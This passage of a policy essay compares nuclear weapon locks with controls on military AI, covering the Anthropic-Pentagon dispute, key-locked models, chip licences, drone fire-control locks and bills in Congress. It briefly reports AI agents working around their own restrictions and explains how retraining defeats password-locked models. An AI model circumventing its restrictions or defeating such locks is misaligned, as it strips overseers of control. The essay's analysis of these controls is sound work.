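On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its decision, either with the same three judges or with the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of "hostility or bad motive". Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The Act lets a Secretary delay notice when an urgent national security interest requires it, so the parties disagree about whether anything was urgent. Michael's hopeful email of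 4 March suggests that nothing was, although American forces were in combat at the time.

Anthropic warned in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably take the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, but three cases are a small basis for a forecast. For now the September ruling stands, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 Act despite Anthropic's victory in California.

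### Usage restrictions after the rulings

Both cases were about how the Pentagon may treat a vendor that insists on usage restrictions. Nobody asked either court to enforce or strike out the two bans. The vendor and the Pentagon can each still refuse a contract if they disagree about such terms.

Vendors that train refusals into their models without insisting on contractual bans are in a less certain position. If a product can be a supply-chain risk just because its built-in restrictions sometimes stop a task, nearly every commercial model might qualify, including OpenAI's. The Pentagon could reply that OpenAI accepted its terms on lawful use, but then whether a product counts as a risk would depend mostly on the vendor's contract and very little on the refusals.

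It is also unclear how far a company's freedom of speech protects it in a contract dispute. Lin's ruling protects a vendor that is punished for publicly explaining its limits. A vendor that refused privately on the same grounds would find it harder to show retaliation, which gives vendors an incentive to make their disputes with the Pentagon public.

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the government can force a company to supply a model without its restrictions. Removing those restrictions might take more than deleting a contract clause. If the Pentagon wanted a model that refused fewer requests, the government would have to order the company's engineers to train a new product that the company thought unsafe.

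Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not put Claude back on the Pentagon's networks. Lin's order leaves the Pentagon free to lawfully end its contracts with the company and give the work to another vendor.

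## Which lessons about design carry over to AI models?

Unlike a warhead, which is a single physical object that does one catastrophic thing, an AI model is a file of numbers that its holder can copy and use for thousands of things, most of them harmless. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses nuclear arms control as its main guide to military AI but concedes that no historical analogy captures AI perfectly. A loose analogy is enough to explain what is at stake, but an engineer who wants to borrow a design also needs to know why it worked on warheads and whether the same condition holds for a model.

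### The lock and the release path

Wiesner argued in 1962 that a lock adds little risk if the code is sent with the order, and the arithmetic supports him. Engineers could treat the lock and the release path as separate problems because they could test each alone. They tested the lock on a bench and the release path with simulated messages.

AI meets this condition only in part, because no commander can send a code that overrides a refusal trained into a model. If the model wrongly refuses a lawful request, the user can reword the request, try another model or wait for the vendor to train a new one.

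Even so, it helps to ask whether a complaint is about the lock or the release path. Judge Katsas worried that Claude might refuse a task, which would be a fault in the lock. The Pentagon could measure this by running several thousand realistic military requests and counting the refusals. Emil Michael complained about having to call Anthropic for an exception, which is a fault in the release path, and the Pentagon could measure it by timing how long an exception takes. Retraining the model might satisfy Katsas, and written permission in advance would satisfy Michael, but neither remedy would resolve both complaints.

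The government has dealt with only one part of the release path. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum stops a vendor from withdrawing a model during a war without approval, which The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* calls its most striking provision. The memorandum does not remove refusals that a model already has when it is delivered.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum also calls for models from multiple vendors, which gives users a fallback that no bomb crew had. If two models each wrongly refuse 2 per cent of lawful requests, and their mistakes are independent, both will refuse the same lawful request only once in 2,500 times. But the fallback also helps a user with a forbidden request. If each model lets 10 per cent of those through, a user who tries both will succeed 19 per cent of the time. Adding a second model therefore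 creates a new form of the always/never problem. Independence is also doubtful, because companies train their models in similar ways.

### Controls built into the model

Sandia's engineers put their locks deep inside the weapon because a skilled person could wire around an externally attached lock within hours. This worked because a thief had only one bomb and could ruin it with a single mistake. Someone who has a model's weights, however, can keep an untouched copy, experiment on another and start again after each failure. Limits on tries and self-destruct mechanisms therefore do little to stop them.

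A classifier that screens requests is an attached control, and whoever runs the servers can send requests around it. Trained refusals are built into the model's weights and are copied with them, though further training can weaken them. The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) argues that Anthropic's idea of safety as something built into the model created the central paradox in its dispute with the Pentagon. One reading is that a built-in refusal restrains users who are entitled to an exception as much as those who aren't. A PAL avoided this problem because it was built into the weapon but could be unlocked with a code.

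Another difference from warheads is that AI agents have sometimes worked around their own restrictions, as Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in October 2026.

Researchers have tried to build code locks into AI models. The simplest method is to train a model to hide an ability unless the user's request contains a password. *Locket* (2025), which proposes a way to lock individual features of a model, describes companies' interest in using such passwords to sell premium features. The method is weak against anyone who can retrain the model. Greenblatt and colleagues showed in 2024 that retraining on a small number of examples was enough to recover the hidden ability without the password.

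*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) instead bases the key on how the weights are arranged. The method sets aside about 5 per cent of a model's weights, grouped into small working units. The secret key lists which units must swap places with units in other layers. Anyone can run the published arrangement, but a person with the key can make the swaps and get a second model, with extra abilities, from the same weights.

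Swapping the units of an ordinary model would wreck it, so El Feghali and colleagues trained both arrangements from the start. The movable units learned only from the keyed arrangement, which forced the public one to rely on the other 95 per cent. The researchers then froze that 95 per cent and trained the movable units on restricted material, minimising

keyed model's error on the restricted material + β × drift in the public model's predictions,

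where β sets how heavily the training penalises drift. They tested the method on three harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities:

| Ability | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, learned by a model trained on English | Improved steadily | No improvement |
| Following instructions | Won over 85% of comparisons on a standard test | Won about 15% |
| Recalling 400 invented biographies | All 400 correct | None correct |

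The lock required little extra training. Training took roughly 5 per cent more computation when the keyed arrangement was used at only every twentieth step, and the public model needed about 6 per cent more steps to match an ordinary one.

El Feghali and colleagues then tested their lock by simulating a thief who had half the biographies and retrained the public model on them. After 100 passes, the model still could not recall any of the other half. A thief with part of the key did no better until he had more than 90 per cent of it, so he would see almost no sign that he was getting closer. Guessing the key is hopeless, because even the smaller model's key contains about 48,000 bits of information, compared with about 40 for a twelve-digit PAL code.

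However, a thief might not have to guess, because the restricted training left traces in the weights. A simple test could partly identify the movable units, though not how to rearrange them. El Feghali and colleagues offer no formal proof of security. Their models had 180 million and 650 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and the researchers warn that larger models may leak information in new ways.

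The same experiment points to a more serious problem for military use, because the public model learned the half of the biographies that the thief did have as quickly as an ordinary model would. The lock protects what the vendor has hidden, but it doesn't stop the holder from teaching the model the same ability from other material. The Department of Energy hopes for nuclear locks that nobody can defeat without remanufacturing the weapon. Retraining a model is the equivalent of remanufacturing a weapon, and the Pentagon has computers and plenty of its own data on targets.

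Someone who has made the swaps can save the unlocked model, and the vendor cannot lock that copy again. Bomb crews, by contrast, could relock a weapon that had a category B lock if the order to use it was cancelled.

Other designs make different assumptions about who the attacker is. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes corrupting a few sensitive weights so that the whole model is useless until a key restores them. This guards against theft but does not limit what an authorised user does once the model is restored. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) gives users separate keys for general questions, programming and mathematics, and trains the model to return only a "blocked" marker to anyone without one. It assumes that the attacker does not control a secret held on the server, but on a military network the customer may well run the server.

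Building controls into a model still makes sense against a thief, a junior officer or an ally who has borrowed the model, because they probably can't retrain it. It works much less well against a customer that has the weights, data and computers to do so, and vendors' restrictions on the Pentagon are aimed at that kind of customer.

### Controls built into the chip

A model needs chips to run on, and chips are hard to copy. The nearest thing to a PAL in current AI research is therefore a proposal for hardware. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would scatter thousands of small "security blocks" across every AI chip, each controlling a minor but essential piece of the circuitry. A block works as follows:

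1. It starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip is switched on.
2. It generates a long random number, which the chip's owner passes to whoever authorises use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance, and at zero the block stops its piece of the chip.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The chip holds the information needed to check a signature but not to produce one, so a thief who takes it apart finds no secret code. He would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of a leading Nvidia chip.

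Nobody has built such a chip. Petrie aims to stop unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, which suits the problem of a rival secretly training a powerful model. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so an army that unlocked a few dozen might have enough for a headquarters.

Timing is another obstacle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats Petrie's warning that new hardware takes years to design and longer to displace what people already own. Updating the software inside existing chips could introduce licences sooner, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this approach "very unlikely to be secure against state actors" without extra measures such as security cameras. Engineers could replace the bad batteries in the first PALs, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), fixing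 a flaw in a lock built into the silicon might require replacing millions of expensive chips.

A lock that shuts down a whole chip would also disrupt other work on the same system, according to *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), which proposes slowing the chip by degrees instead. The paper adds that most schemes for enforcing rules through hardware are still policy proposals that nobody could yet build.

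### Acts that a lock can recognise

Setting off a nuclear weapon requires getting electrical energy to its detonators, so designers could block that path without knowing the user's purpose. Most uses of an AI model have no comparable step to block. A chip can count operations, but it does the same arithmetic for a weather forecast as for a list of targets. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a scheme for governing AI agents with signed licences, works within this limit. Hardware would enforce a budget and an expiry date, while people and institutions outside the device would judge whether the agent had done any harm.

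A filter has to detect a forbidden act from the wording of a request. In the earlier example of 100,000 requests, ten of them forbidden, suppose a filter catches 90 per cent of the forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of the lawful ones. About 92 per cent of its blocks would be errors. For even half of its blocks to be correct, it could wrongly block only about 0.009 per cent of lawful requests, roughly an eleventh as many. A PAL avoids this problem because it only checks a code.

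These figures hold only if a forbidden request looks at least a little different from a lawful one, and surveillance requests may not. Suppose an analyst builds a profile of an American citizen through 50 searches, for an address, a car registration, a travel booking and so on. If each search looks like routine work, the filter has a 0.1 per cent chance of blocking it, and the chance that it blocks any of the 50 is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. Even if the filter blocked one, a reviewer would see a single search among a hundred false alarms.

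A better design would count how many searches concern the same person and require separate authorisation at, say, the twentieth. Crossing that threshold is a definable act, so a lock can guard it. But an analyst could divide the work among colleagues, and the system would have to record whom everyone was looking up, which would create another sensitive database about Americans.

Autonomous weapons are a better fit, because at some point a command to fire has to reach the weapon. Some weapons already have a suitable place for a lock. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still decide whether to attack. Just Security adds that only doctrine and policy keep some weapons from working without an operator. A coded switch could guard the change to autonomous mode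 on such a weapon, much as a PAL guards the arming of a bomb.

The switch would have to respond to what the weapon is doing rather than to its official category. A loitering munition, for example, is a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that such a weapon may shift between human-authorised and AI-executed modes while operating.

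It is also harder than it seems to tell when a human has chosen the target. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, an operator may select "a particular formation of enemy tanks", but not a type of tank, which is too general. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation seen 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether a drone may then hunt for a single tank that probably belonged to the formation. A lock can require a new authorisation for each tank, but only if someone has decided beforehand that it should.

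So a technical lock could largely enforce Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons, but its other ban, on mass surveillance, would still depend on rules, records and people who read them.

### When communications fail

A locked bomb in a bunker does nothing when its radio link fails, so staying locked is a safe default. The main drawback is a weaker ability to retaliate. The Navy considered that unacceptable for its submarines and let crews cut into the safes. In both cases, people chose the default in peacetime. They can do the same for AI, but no single default suits every function. A drone that loses its link in flight has to do something within seconds, while a model that summarises reports can keep working.

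The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons explicitly required that, if communications failed, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles could not choose and attack targets that nobody had already selected. The version that replaced it, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), omits this rule, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has much the same effect because an operator must select the targets in any case. The 2023 version also requires any weapon to break off an attack, or get new input from an operator, if it cannot finish the attack within the limits its commander intended.

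Regaining contact creates a problem that the nuclear designers hardly faced. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, describes it in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A drone under electronic attack loses its communications link and satellite positioning, and correctly gives up its permission to fire. If the software restores that permission as soon as the link briefly returns, the enemy can influence when the drone may shoot by switching a jammer on and off.

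His rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." The drone should lose a permission as soon as the evidence for it fails, and regain it only after the evidence has stayed good for some time, an independent sensor has agreed, or an operator has approved it again. He lets the exact requirement vary by mission, because a gun defending a base against a salvo of missiles can't wait as long as a drone flying near civilians.

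Oktenli raises the obvious objection that an enemy who knows the rule will jam constantly to avoid attack. He answers that a drone without permission to fire can still navigate, watch, follow a target or relay messages, and that firing on bad evidence would not defeat the jamming. The drone's other uses reduce the loss, but the target still survives, as it would if a bomb's code had not arrived.

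Designers of chip licences face the same choice and have several answers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that a chip can check its licence offline and renew it when a connection is available. A courier could also bring a new licence on a drive. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that a chip whose licence has expired could run at reduced capacity instead of stopping.

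Petrie would make licences last for days to allow time to restore communications. With a three-day licence renewed every day, a unit could work through an outage of at least two days, while a thief could use a stolen computer for up to three. But his security blocks reset to zero when the chip loses power. A headquarters that lost its communications and then its generator would lose its AI, however many days were left on the licence. A military version would need to store the remaining allowance without power, and a thief would then try to tamper with that memory.

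### Checking the setting and practising the release

McNamara believed for decades that he had made sure the Minuteman missiles were locked. He would have learned otherwise by visiting a launch centre, where the panel showed its setting in plain digits. But an inspector cannot read an AI model's restrictions from its weights, and can check them only by sending the model forbidden requests and seeing what it does.

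If a model refuses 300 forbidden test requests in a row, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its true failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 refusals without a failure. Software can run that many tests in an afternoon, but the figures apply only to requests like those tested, and someone trying to get past the refusals will look for a different kind of request.

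The battlefield will also differ from the test. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They warn that repeatedly adjusting a model during tests in one region can make it perform worse elsewhere, even in environments it was trained on.

Every new version of a model also makes earlier test results less reliable. The directive requires the Pentagon to retest a weapon after changes to check that they haven't weakened critical safety features. That rule does not cover a model that only advises officers, although Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of their release. Tests would have to be largely automated to keep up with that schedule.

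A lock on a weapon's fire control is much easier to check, because it should reject every command without a valid authorisation. Oktenli suggests that testers also plot what a weapon is permitted to do over time while they jam and deceive it. This could show whether the weapon loses permissions when it should, regains them too early or keeps switching between the two.

Practising the authorisation procedure carries over well to AI. Nuclear crews had training codes, and an AI system could accept practice authorisations that go through every step except the last. Both machines and people must be able to tell practice messages from real ones. In November 1979 somebody loaded a training tape into a working American warning computer, which caused a false alarm of a Soviet attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* says that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly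 have mistaken the false alarm for a real attack.

### A release procedure for approving a strike

A procedure for one function can combine these lessons. Suppose a model studies drone video and proposes targets, which armed drones can then attack. The lock is in each drone's fire control, which ignores any attack command without a valid authorisation. The times below are only examples.

| Question | Rule |
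|---|---|
| Who holds the authorisation? | The commander who is already entitled to order the strike, using a personal signing key. The model and the vendor have no key. |
| How does it arrive? | In the same message as the order. The drone checks the signature itself, without contacting anyone. |
| What does it cover? | Named targets, an area, a maximum number of weapons and one version of the model. |
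| How long does it last? | Twenty minutes, or until the drone loses track of the target. Only a new approval can restore it. |
| What if the link fails? | The drone may finish an attack on an approved target that it has followed without a break. Otherwise it watches or returns. |
| What does the system log? | The model's proposal, the evidence on the commander's screen, the time of each decision, and every refusal, expiry and attack. |

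Suppose the commander approves an attack on three rocket launchers at 10:00, and the enemy jams the link at 10:12. The first drone has followed its launcher throughout and destroys it. The second lost sight of its launcher behind some trees for 40 seconds and now sees a similar vehicle on the far side. Its authorisation has lapsed, so it does not attack. The vehicle may have been the launcher, in which case it escaped because of the lock, or it may have been a civilian lorry.

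The twenty minutes should vary with the surroundings. NSCAI, a commission that advised Congress and the President on AI, thought that one human authorisation could cover the later steps of an attack, but that a weapon operating for a long time in a city might need approval more often. The whole procedure is stricter than American policy, which has no general requirement for a human in the loop (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

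The commander's judgement is the weakest part of the system. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a leader who formally makes the decision but whose only information comes from the AI, and notes that people tend to defer to computers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wants AI systems to explain their recommendations in terms a commander can understand, and the military to document every use. The model's explanation would not be an independent check on its recommendation, so the commander's screen should also show the original video and at least one source that the model did not process.

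An inspector could use the log to spot when approval has become a formality, without knowing anything about the model. For example, a commander who approved 60 targets in an hour spent an average of no more than a minute on each. But the Pentagon would keep the log and control the drones' software, so a vendor could not enforce the procedure or find out that a unit had switched it off.

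## Which lessons about governance carry over to AI models?

Several institutions were responsible for the locks on American nuclear weapons. Engineers at laboratories working for the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, built the first ones without waiting for instructions. A congressional committee pressed for them after inspecting NATO bases in 1960. President Kennedy ordered them for more weapons than the committee had wanted, and the government that owned the weapons also held the codes. In the dispute over Claude, Anthropic alone built the model, judged the danger, wrote the limits and tried to hold the Pentagon to them. Because several institutions were involved in the nuclear case, supporters of the Pentagon can cite Kennedy's order, supporters of Anthropic can cite the engineers' initiative, and supporters of legislation can cite the committee's pressure.

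### The claim of an elected government

AI companies, including Anthropic, spent years comparing their technology to nuclear weapons and asking for controls on its spread. *The Non-Proliferation Trap*, a commentary from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argues that this comparison has backfired. If AI is as powerful as a nuclear weapon, an elected government has a stronger claim to control it than a company does. The history of the locks fits this view, because Sandia's engineers had no say over when the President could use the weapons. Joel Thayer reaches a similar conclusion about vendors without relying on nuclear history.

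The best reply is that Kennedy used his authority to restrain his own forces, whereas the "any lawful use" term removes a vendor's limits without adding public ones, so the precedent gives the term little support. The Pentagon could answer that existing law and its directive on autonomous weapons already serve as public limits, but it can rewrite the directive itself. The elected government in 1962 also included members of Congress who had caught the Pentagon stretching a law, so an argument for the authority of elected government does not automatically extend to the Secretary of Defense.

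The argument also depends on a premise that the Takshashila Institution doubts, because it expects armed forces to use generative AI mostly for text, code and analysis, not for deciding whom to kill. That exposes a tension in Anthropic's position, but it doesn't give the Pentagon a special claim to control the technology.

### The nuclear comparison as politics

A Takshashila Institution commentary calls the nuclear comparison an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules so that only a few responsible firms may build a dangerous technology, leaving those few with less competition. It also cites Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery and thinks the incentives to build rival models are too strong for a few companies to remain in charge, and that open development would ultimately be safer. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) also argues that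 nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

A comparison between AI and nuclear weapons can be accurate even if a company profits from it, but that criticism is a good reason to specify what is being compared. Treating AI as a bomb suggests secrecy and very few owners. The comparison with locks assumes only that an organisation has a powerful tool, that some of its members might misuse it, and that it wants to prevent this without making the tool useless. Those assumptions could hold for something far less destructive than a warhead.

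Officials can also use the comparison selectively. Worries about custody delayed warhead shipments to Europe in 1961. Hegseth's strategy accepts imperfect alignment in order to move faster, although someone who thinks AI is too dangerous to leave to a company might expect the Pentagon to be as cautious as officials were then.

### Builders who press for limits

Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, come closest to the view that builders must press for limits. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, they argue that researchers must take a leading role because diplomats lack the technical means to verify limits on military AI. Their example is a treaty that banned one Soviet missile but not another that looked the same from outside. Specialists made it possible to check the ban by developing an instrument that told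 the two missiles apart by the neutrons they emitted.

The locks are arguably a better example than the treaty. Harold Agnew saw a danger in arrangements that the Joint Chiefs thought satisfactory, and Sandia had a suitable switch before the government had written a requirement for one. Amodei similarly argues that Anthropic's limits come from knowing how its models fail.

But Agnew could only try to persuade the government, and had no power to withhold a warhead if it said no. Anthropic both warned the Pentagon and refused to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. Agnew's example supports the warning much better than the refusal. Builders also have their own preferences. General Taylor found in 1962 that the laboratories were setting their own objectives, and a vendor may favour limits that suit its reputation.

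This reply assumes that builders have somewhere to take a warning. Agnew could go to a committee that had legal powers and an interest in the subject. Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude, and no comparable committee exists for military AI. A company in that position may rely on its contract because it has few other options.

Fujimoto and Benz defend the nuclear comparison partly because it offers the longest record of hostile superpowers building trust through verification. That record is worth studying before negotiating with China, but it is less relevant to usage restrictions, where the dispute is between an American buyer and an American seller.

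### The case for legislation

Brianna Rosen, who runs a technology policy programme at Oxford, thinks the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic arose because Congress had left gaps in the law. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, she argues that contracts are no substitute for public rules. For example, she says neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's prohibit mass surveillance of foreigners, a practice that has long worried American allies. In *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, Getto (2026) also wants the law to set the limits, rather than the Pentagon or Silicon Valley alone. He would require public audits of AI-assisted decisions that kill civilians.

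No statute required the locks on nuclear weapons. Kennedy ordered them in a memorandum, while Congress asked questions, objected to shipments and considered the funding request. A statute did cover custody of the weapons, but the executive branch had interpreted it loosely, and lawyers could similarly stretch a law about human judgement over AI weapons. The custody law mattered in the end because members of Congress visited the bases to see whether anyone was following it.

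So the nuclear case supports legislation combined with inspection. It gives little reason to expect much from legislation alone.

### When the buyer can go elsewhere

American warheads came from one government source, so a commander who disliked a lock could not order an unlocked bomb from another supplier. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI signed an agreement within about a day. The Pentagon can also use open-weight models, which it can run on its own computers because their developers publish the weights.

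Suppose eight vendors could each supply a suitable model, and each is 80 per cent likely to hold firm on a certain ban. If they decide independently, the chance that all eight hold firm is 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. The Pentagon would find a willing seller about five times in six, even though most vendors supported the ban. Real vendors watch one another, so if one gives way, the others may become more likely to do the same.

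A ban by one vendor therefore mostly determines who gets the contract. This means Anthropic's restrictions protect the public less, but it also gives the Pentagon less reason to complain of a veto, because it can buy another model. The value of that option depends on the alternatives. The Pentagon allowed itself about six months to remove Claude, and its officials later discussed using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive areas. A vendor with a large lead has more power to insist on its terms.

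Kennedy's order restricted the user of a nuclear weapon, whichever laboratory had designed it. A law could likewise restrict the user of an AI model, whichever company built it. Such a law would also be compatible with contracts that allow "any lawful use", because they would not allow a use that Congress had banned.

### Limits that permit wider use

The armed services accepted nuclear locks more readily when the locks let them spread weapons out or employ fewer people. The evidence for a similar effect in AI is mixed. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits when it first wanted Claude, but Claude could work without them, and other vendors soon offered models on looser terms.

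In Congress, supporters of limits are offering a similar bargain. Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* begins by stating that the armed forces must "aggressively adopt" AI. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed have also written a bill, and its summary, the Office of Senator Coons' *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), calls for speed "matched with care". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the Coons-Reed bill into its draft of the annual defence bill, which also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. The Republican majority accepted the text. This suggests that the bargain appeals to senators, but it doesn't show that officers will welcome the limits.

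Accepting a limit in exchange for greater use makes more sense for weapons than for surveillance. A commander might send an autonomous drone near a town only if he trusted it to stay inside a boundary, so the limit would let him use the drone where he otherwise couldn't. An intelligence agency gains nothing similar from a ban on monitoring Americans, so someone else would have to impose it.

### Compliance on paper

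Strategic Air Command formally accepted locks on its Minuteman missiles but, by Blair's account, left its crews able to launch without an outside code. The AI equivalent would be an officer who formally approves every strike but has no time to examine any of them.

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites reports that the United States selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign in Iran. That was ten times as many as it could process before it had Maven, its AI targeting platform. One officer reviewing 1,000 targets without a break would have had 86 seconds for each, while ten officers splitting them would have had about 14 minutes. The public doesn't know how many people reviewed the targets or how long they took. Either case would satisfy a rule that only requires human approval.

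The usual American wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment", does not specify how much judgment is required. A critic in Responsible Statecraft objected that Slotkin's bill does not clearly define "appropriate". Just Security found that none of the Senate bills fully defines meaningful human control or specifies how much time and information an operator needs.

According to a report carried by Newswav, the Pentagon insists that it already follows the limits Slotkin wants. That may be true, but McNamara could have given the same assurance about Minuteman in good faith and been wrong.

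Congress can also order inspections and then underfund the inspectors. The Senate committee assigned the testing of AI weapons to the Pentagon's operational test office, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. Waivers can also make a rule ineffective. Tech Policy Press noted that a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security gave agencies sweeping discretion to waive its safeguards, and asked whether new safeguards would become another box-checking exercise.

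The lesson about inspection carries over almost unchanged. Inspecting an AI model will be harder than inspecting a missile base, though, because inspectors have to examine how people use the model as well as its settings.

### Suppliers that keep influence

Pakistan's fear of a kill switch in American locks resembles the Pentagon's suspicion of Anthropic.

American allies have a harder problem, because they depend on both a company and its government. Rosen writes that Anthropic's models reach the British Ministry of Defence mainly through Palantir, an American software company. When the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, allies had to ask whether they could keep using its models in shared systems and who would pay to remove them. In June 2026 the US government used export rules to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic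 removed access for everyone, according to Just Security. An ally that had built a military system around either model could have lost access to the model even if Anthropic approved of how the ally was using it.

France dealt with this problem by building its own nuclear locks with hints from the United States. An AI customer can build its own model, use an open-weight one or run a vendor's model on its own network. Each choice reduces the supplier's power to switch the model off but also makes the supplier's usage restrictions harder to enforce.

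A PAL avoids this conflict because the weapon's owner holds the code. A comparable arrangement for AI would leave control with someone in the customer's government but outside the unit using the model, such as a senior commander or an independent inspector. This would protect the public from a disobedient unit but not from a government that wanted to misuse the model.

### Who could do the Joint Committee's work?

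*The 1946 Law That Put Atomic Bombs Under Civilian Control* (Klein, 2026) traces Congress's postwar choice between civilian and military oversight of atomic weapons to the Atomic Energy Act. The Act also created the Joint Committee, which drew members from both chambers and could send bills to both. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission, and later the Pentagon, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee also had its own technical consultants. Even so, the Pentagon officially told it about the two-key missiles only after it asked.

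No committee has quite this combination of powers over military AI. The armed services, intelligence and appropriations committees can question officials in secret, demand documents and cut budgets, but they divide the subject among them. Rosen points out that OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated their safeguards in private, without congressional oversight. Much of what the public knows about the Anthropic dispute came out because the company sued.

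On 7 December 2026 Slotkin called for a Joint Committee on AI with members from both parties and both chambers, citing the nuclear precedent of the 1940s. She wants it to have "full power to pass laws". If she means that literally, it would have more power than the nuclear committee, which could only propose laws for the two chambers to pass. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* makes a related proposal but focuses mainly on AI that automates AI research.

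Critics came to see the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as too close to the industry it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A joint committee on AI would have to be especially careful to keep its distance from industry, because much of the relevant expertise is inside AI companies, whereas the nuclear committee could consult weapons designers who worked for the government.

### Proposals in Congress

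At a hearing, Slotkin told Pentagon officials that they had "really no law" on the use of AI, according to Newswav. This was an exaggeration, because the defence act for 2026 already requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, as LawAI explains in a commentary. But that requirement does not ban any particular use.

Slotkin introduced her bill on 17 March 2026. Her office argues in the *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) that some military decisions are too consequential for machines, however good AI becomes. The bill would forbid the Pentagon to use AI for:

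- launching or detonating a nuclear weapon;
- monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting people in the United States "without an individualized, articulable legal basis";
- applying lethal force with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".

The surveillance ban applies "regardless of the origin of the data used", so it would cover data the government buys. The ban does not require a judge to approve the legal basis, so the Pentagon would presumably judge its own reasons, at least at first. The weapons ban is looser than Anthropic's because it uses the same "appropriate" standard as the Pentagon's directive. If the bill became law, Anthropic and the Pentagon would have less to argue about on surveillance but could still disagree about weapons.

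The Secretary of Defense could waive only the weapons ban, for up to a year at a time. He would have to make the decision personally and certify both that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver and that the system was no more likely than trained people to produce a result its commander did not intend. The bill sets no limit on renewals. Congress would receive notice within five days after each waiver but would need to pass another law to stop one.

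The comparison with trained people could be a demanding test. Just Security reports that in early trials, Maven identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell to 30 per cent. A weapon that relied on a system with those results should not qualify for a waiver. A newer system might qualify, and the Pentagon would run the tests.

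Several other senators have introduced bills. Adam Schiff's would make a designated commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks, and would require tests with a realistic number of civilians nearby. Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, a Democrat and a Republican, want the Pentagon to study whether relying on AI erodes soldiers' own skills. This table compares the proposals that bear most directly on limits and oversight:

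| Proposal | Who sets the limit | Who can waive it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin's bill | Congress, though the Pentagon interprets "appropriate" | The Secretary of Defense, for the weapons ban only | The Pentagon tests; Congress receives notice of waivers |
| Coons-Reed bill | Congress sets the framework; the Pentagon sorts systems by the human judgement they need | The Secretary can exempt some supervised weapons from review if Congress does not object | The Pentagon tests and monitors |
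| Kirsten Gillibrand's bill | Congress, through rules for high-risk uses | The Pentagon can delay some notices to Congress on security grounds | The Pentagon keeps audit records and reports to Congress |
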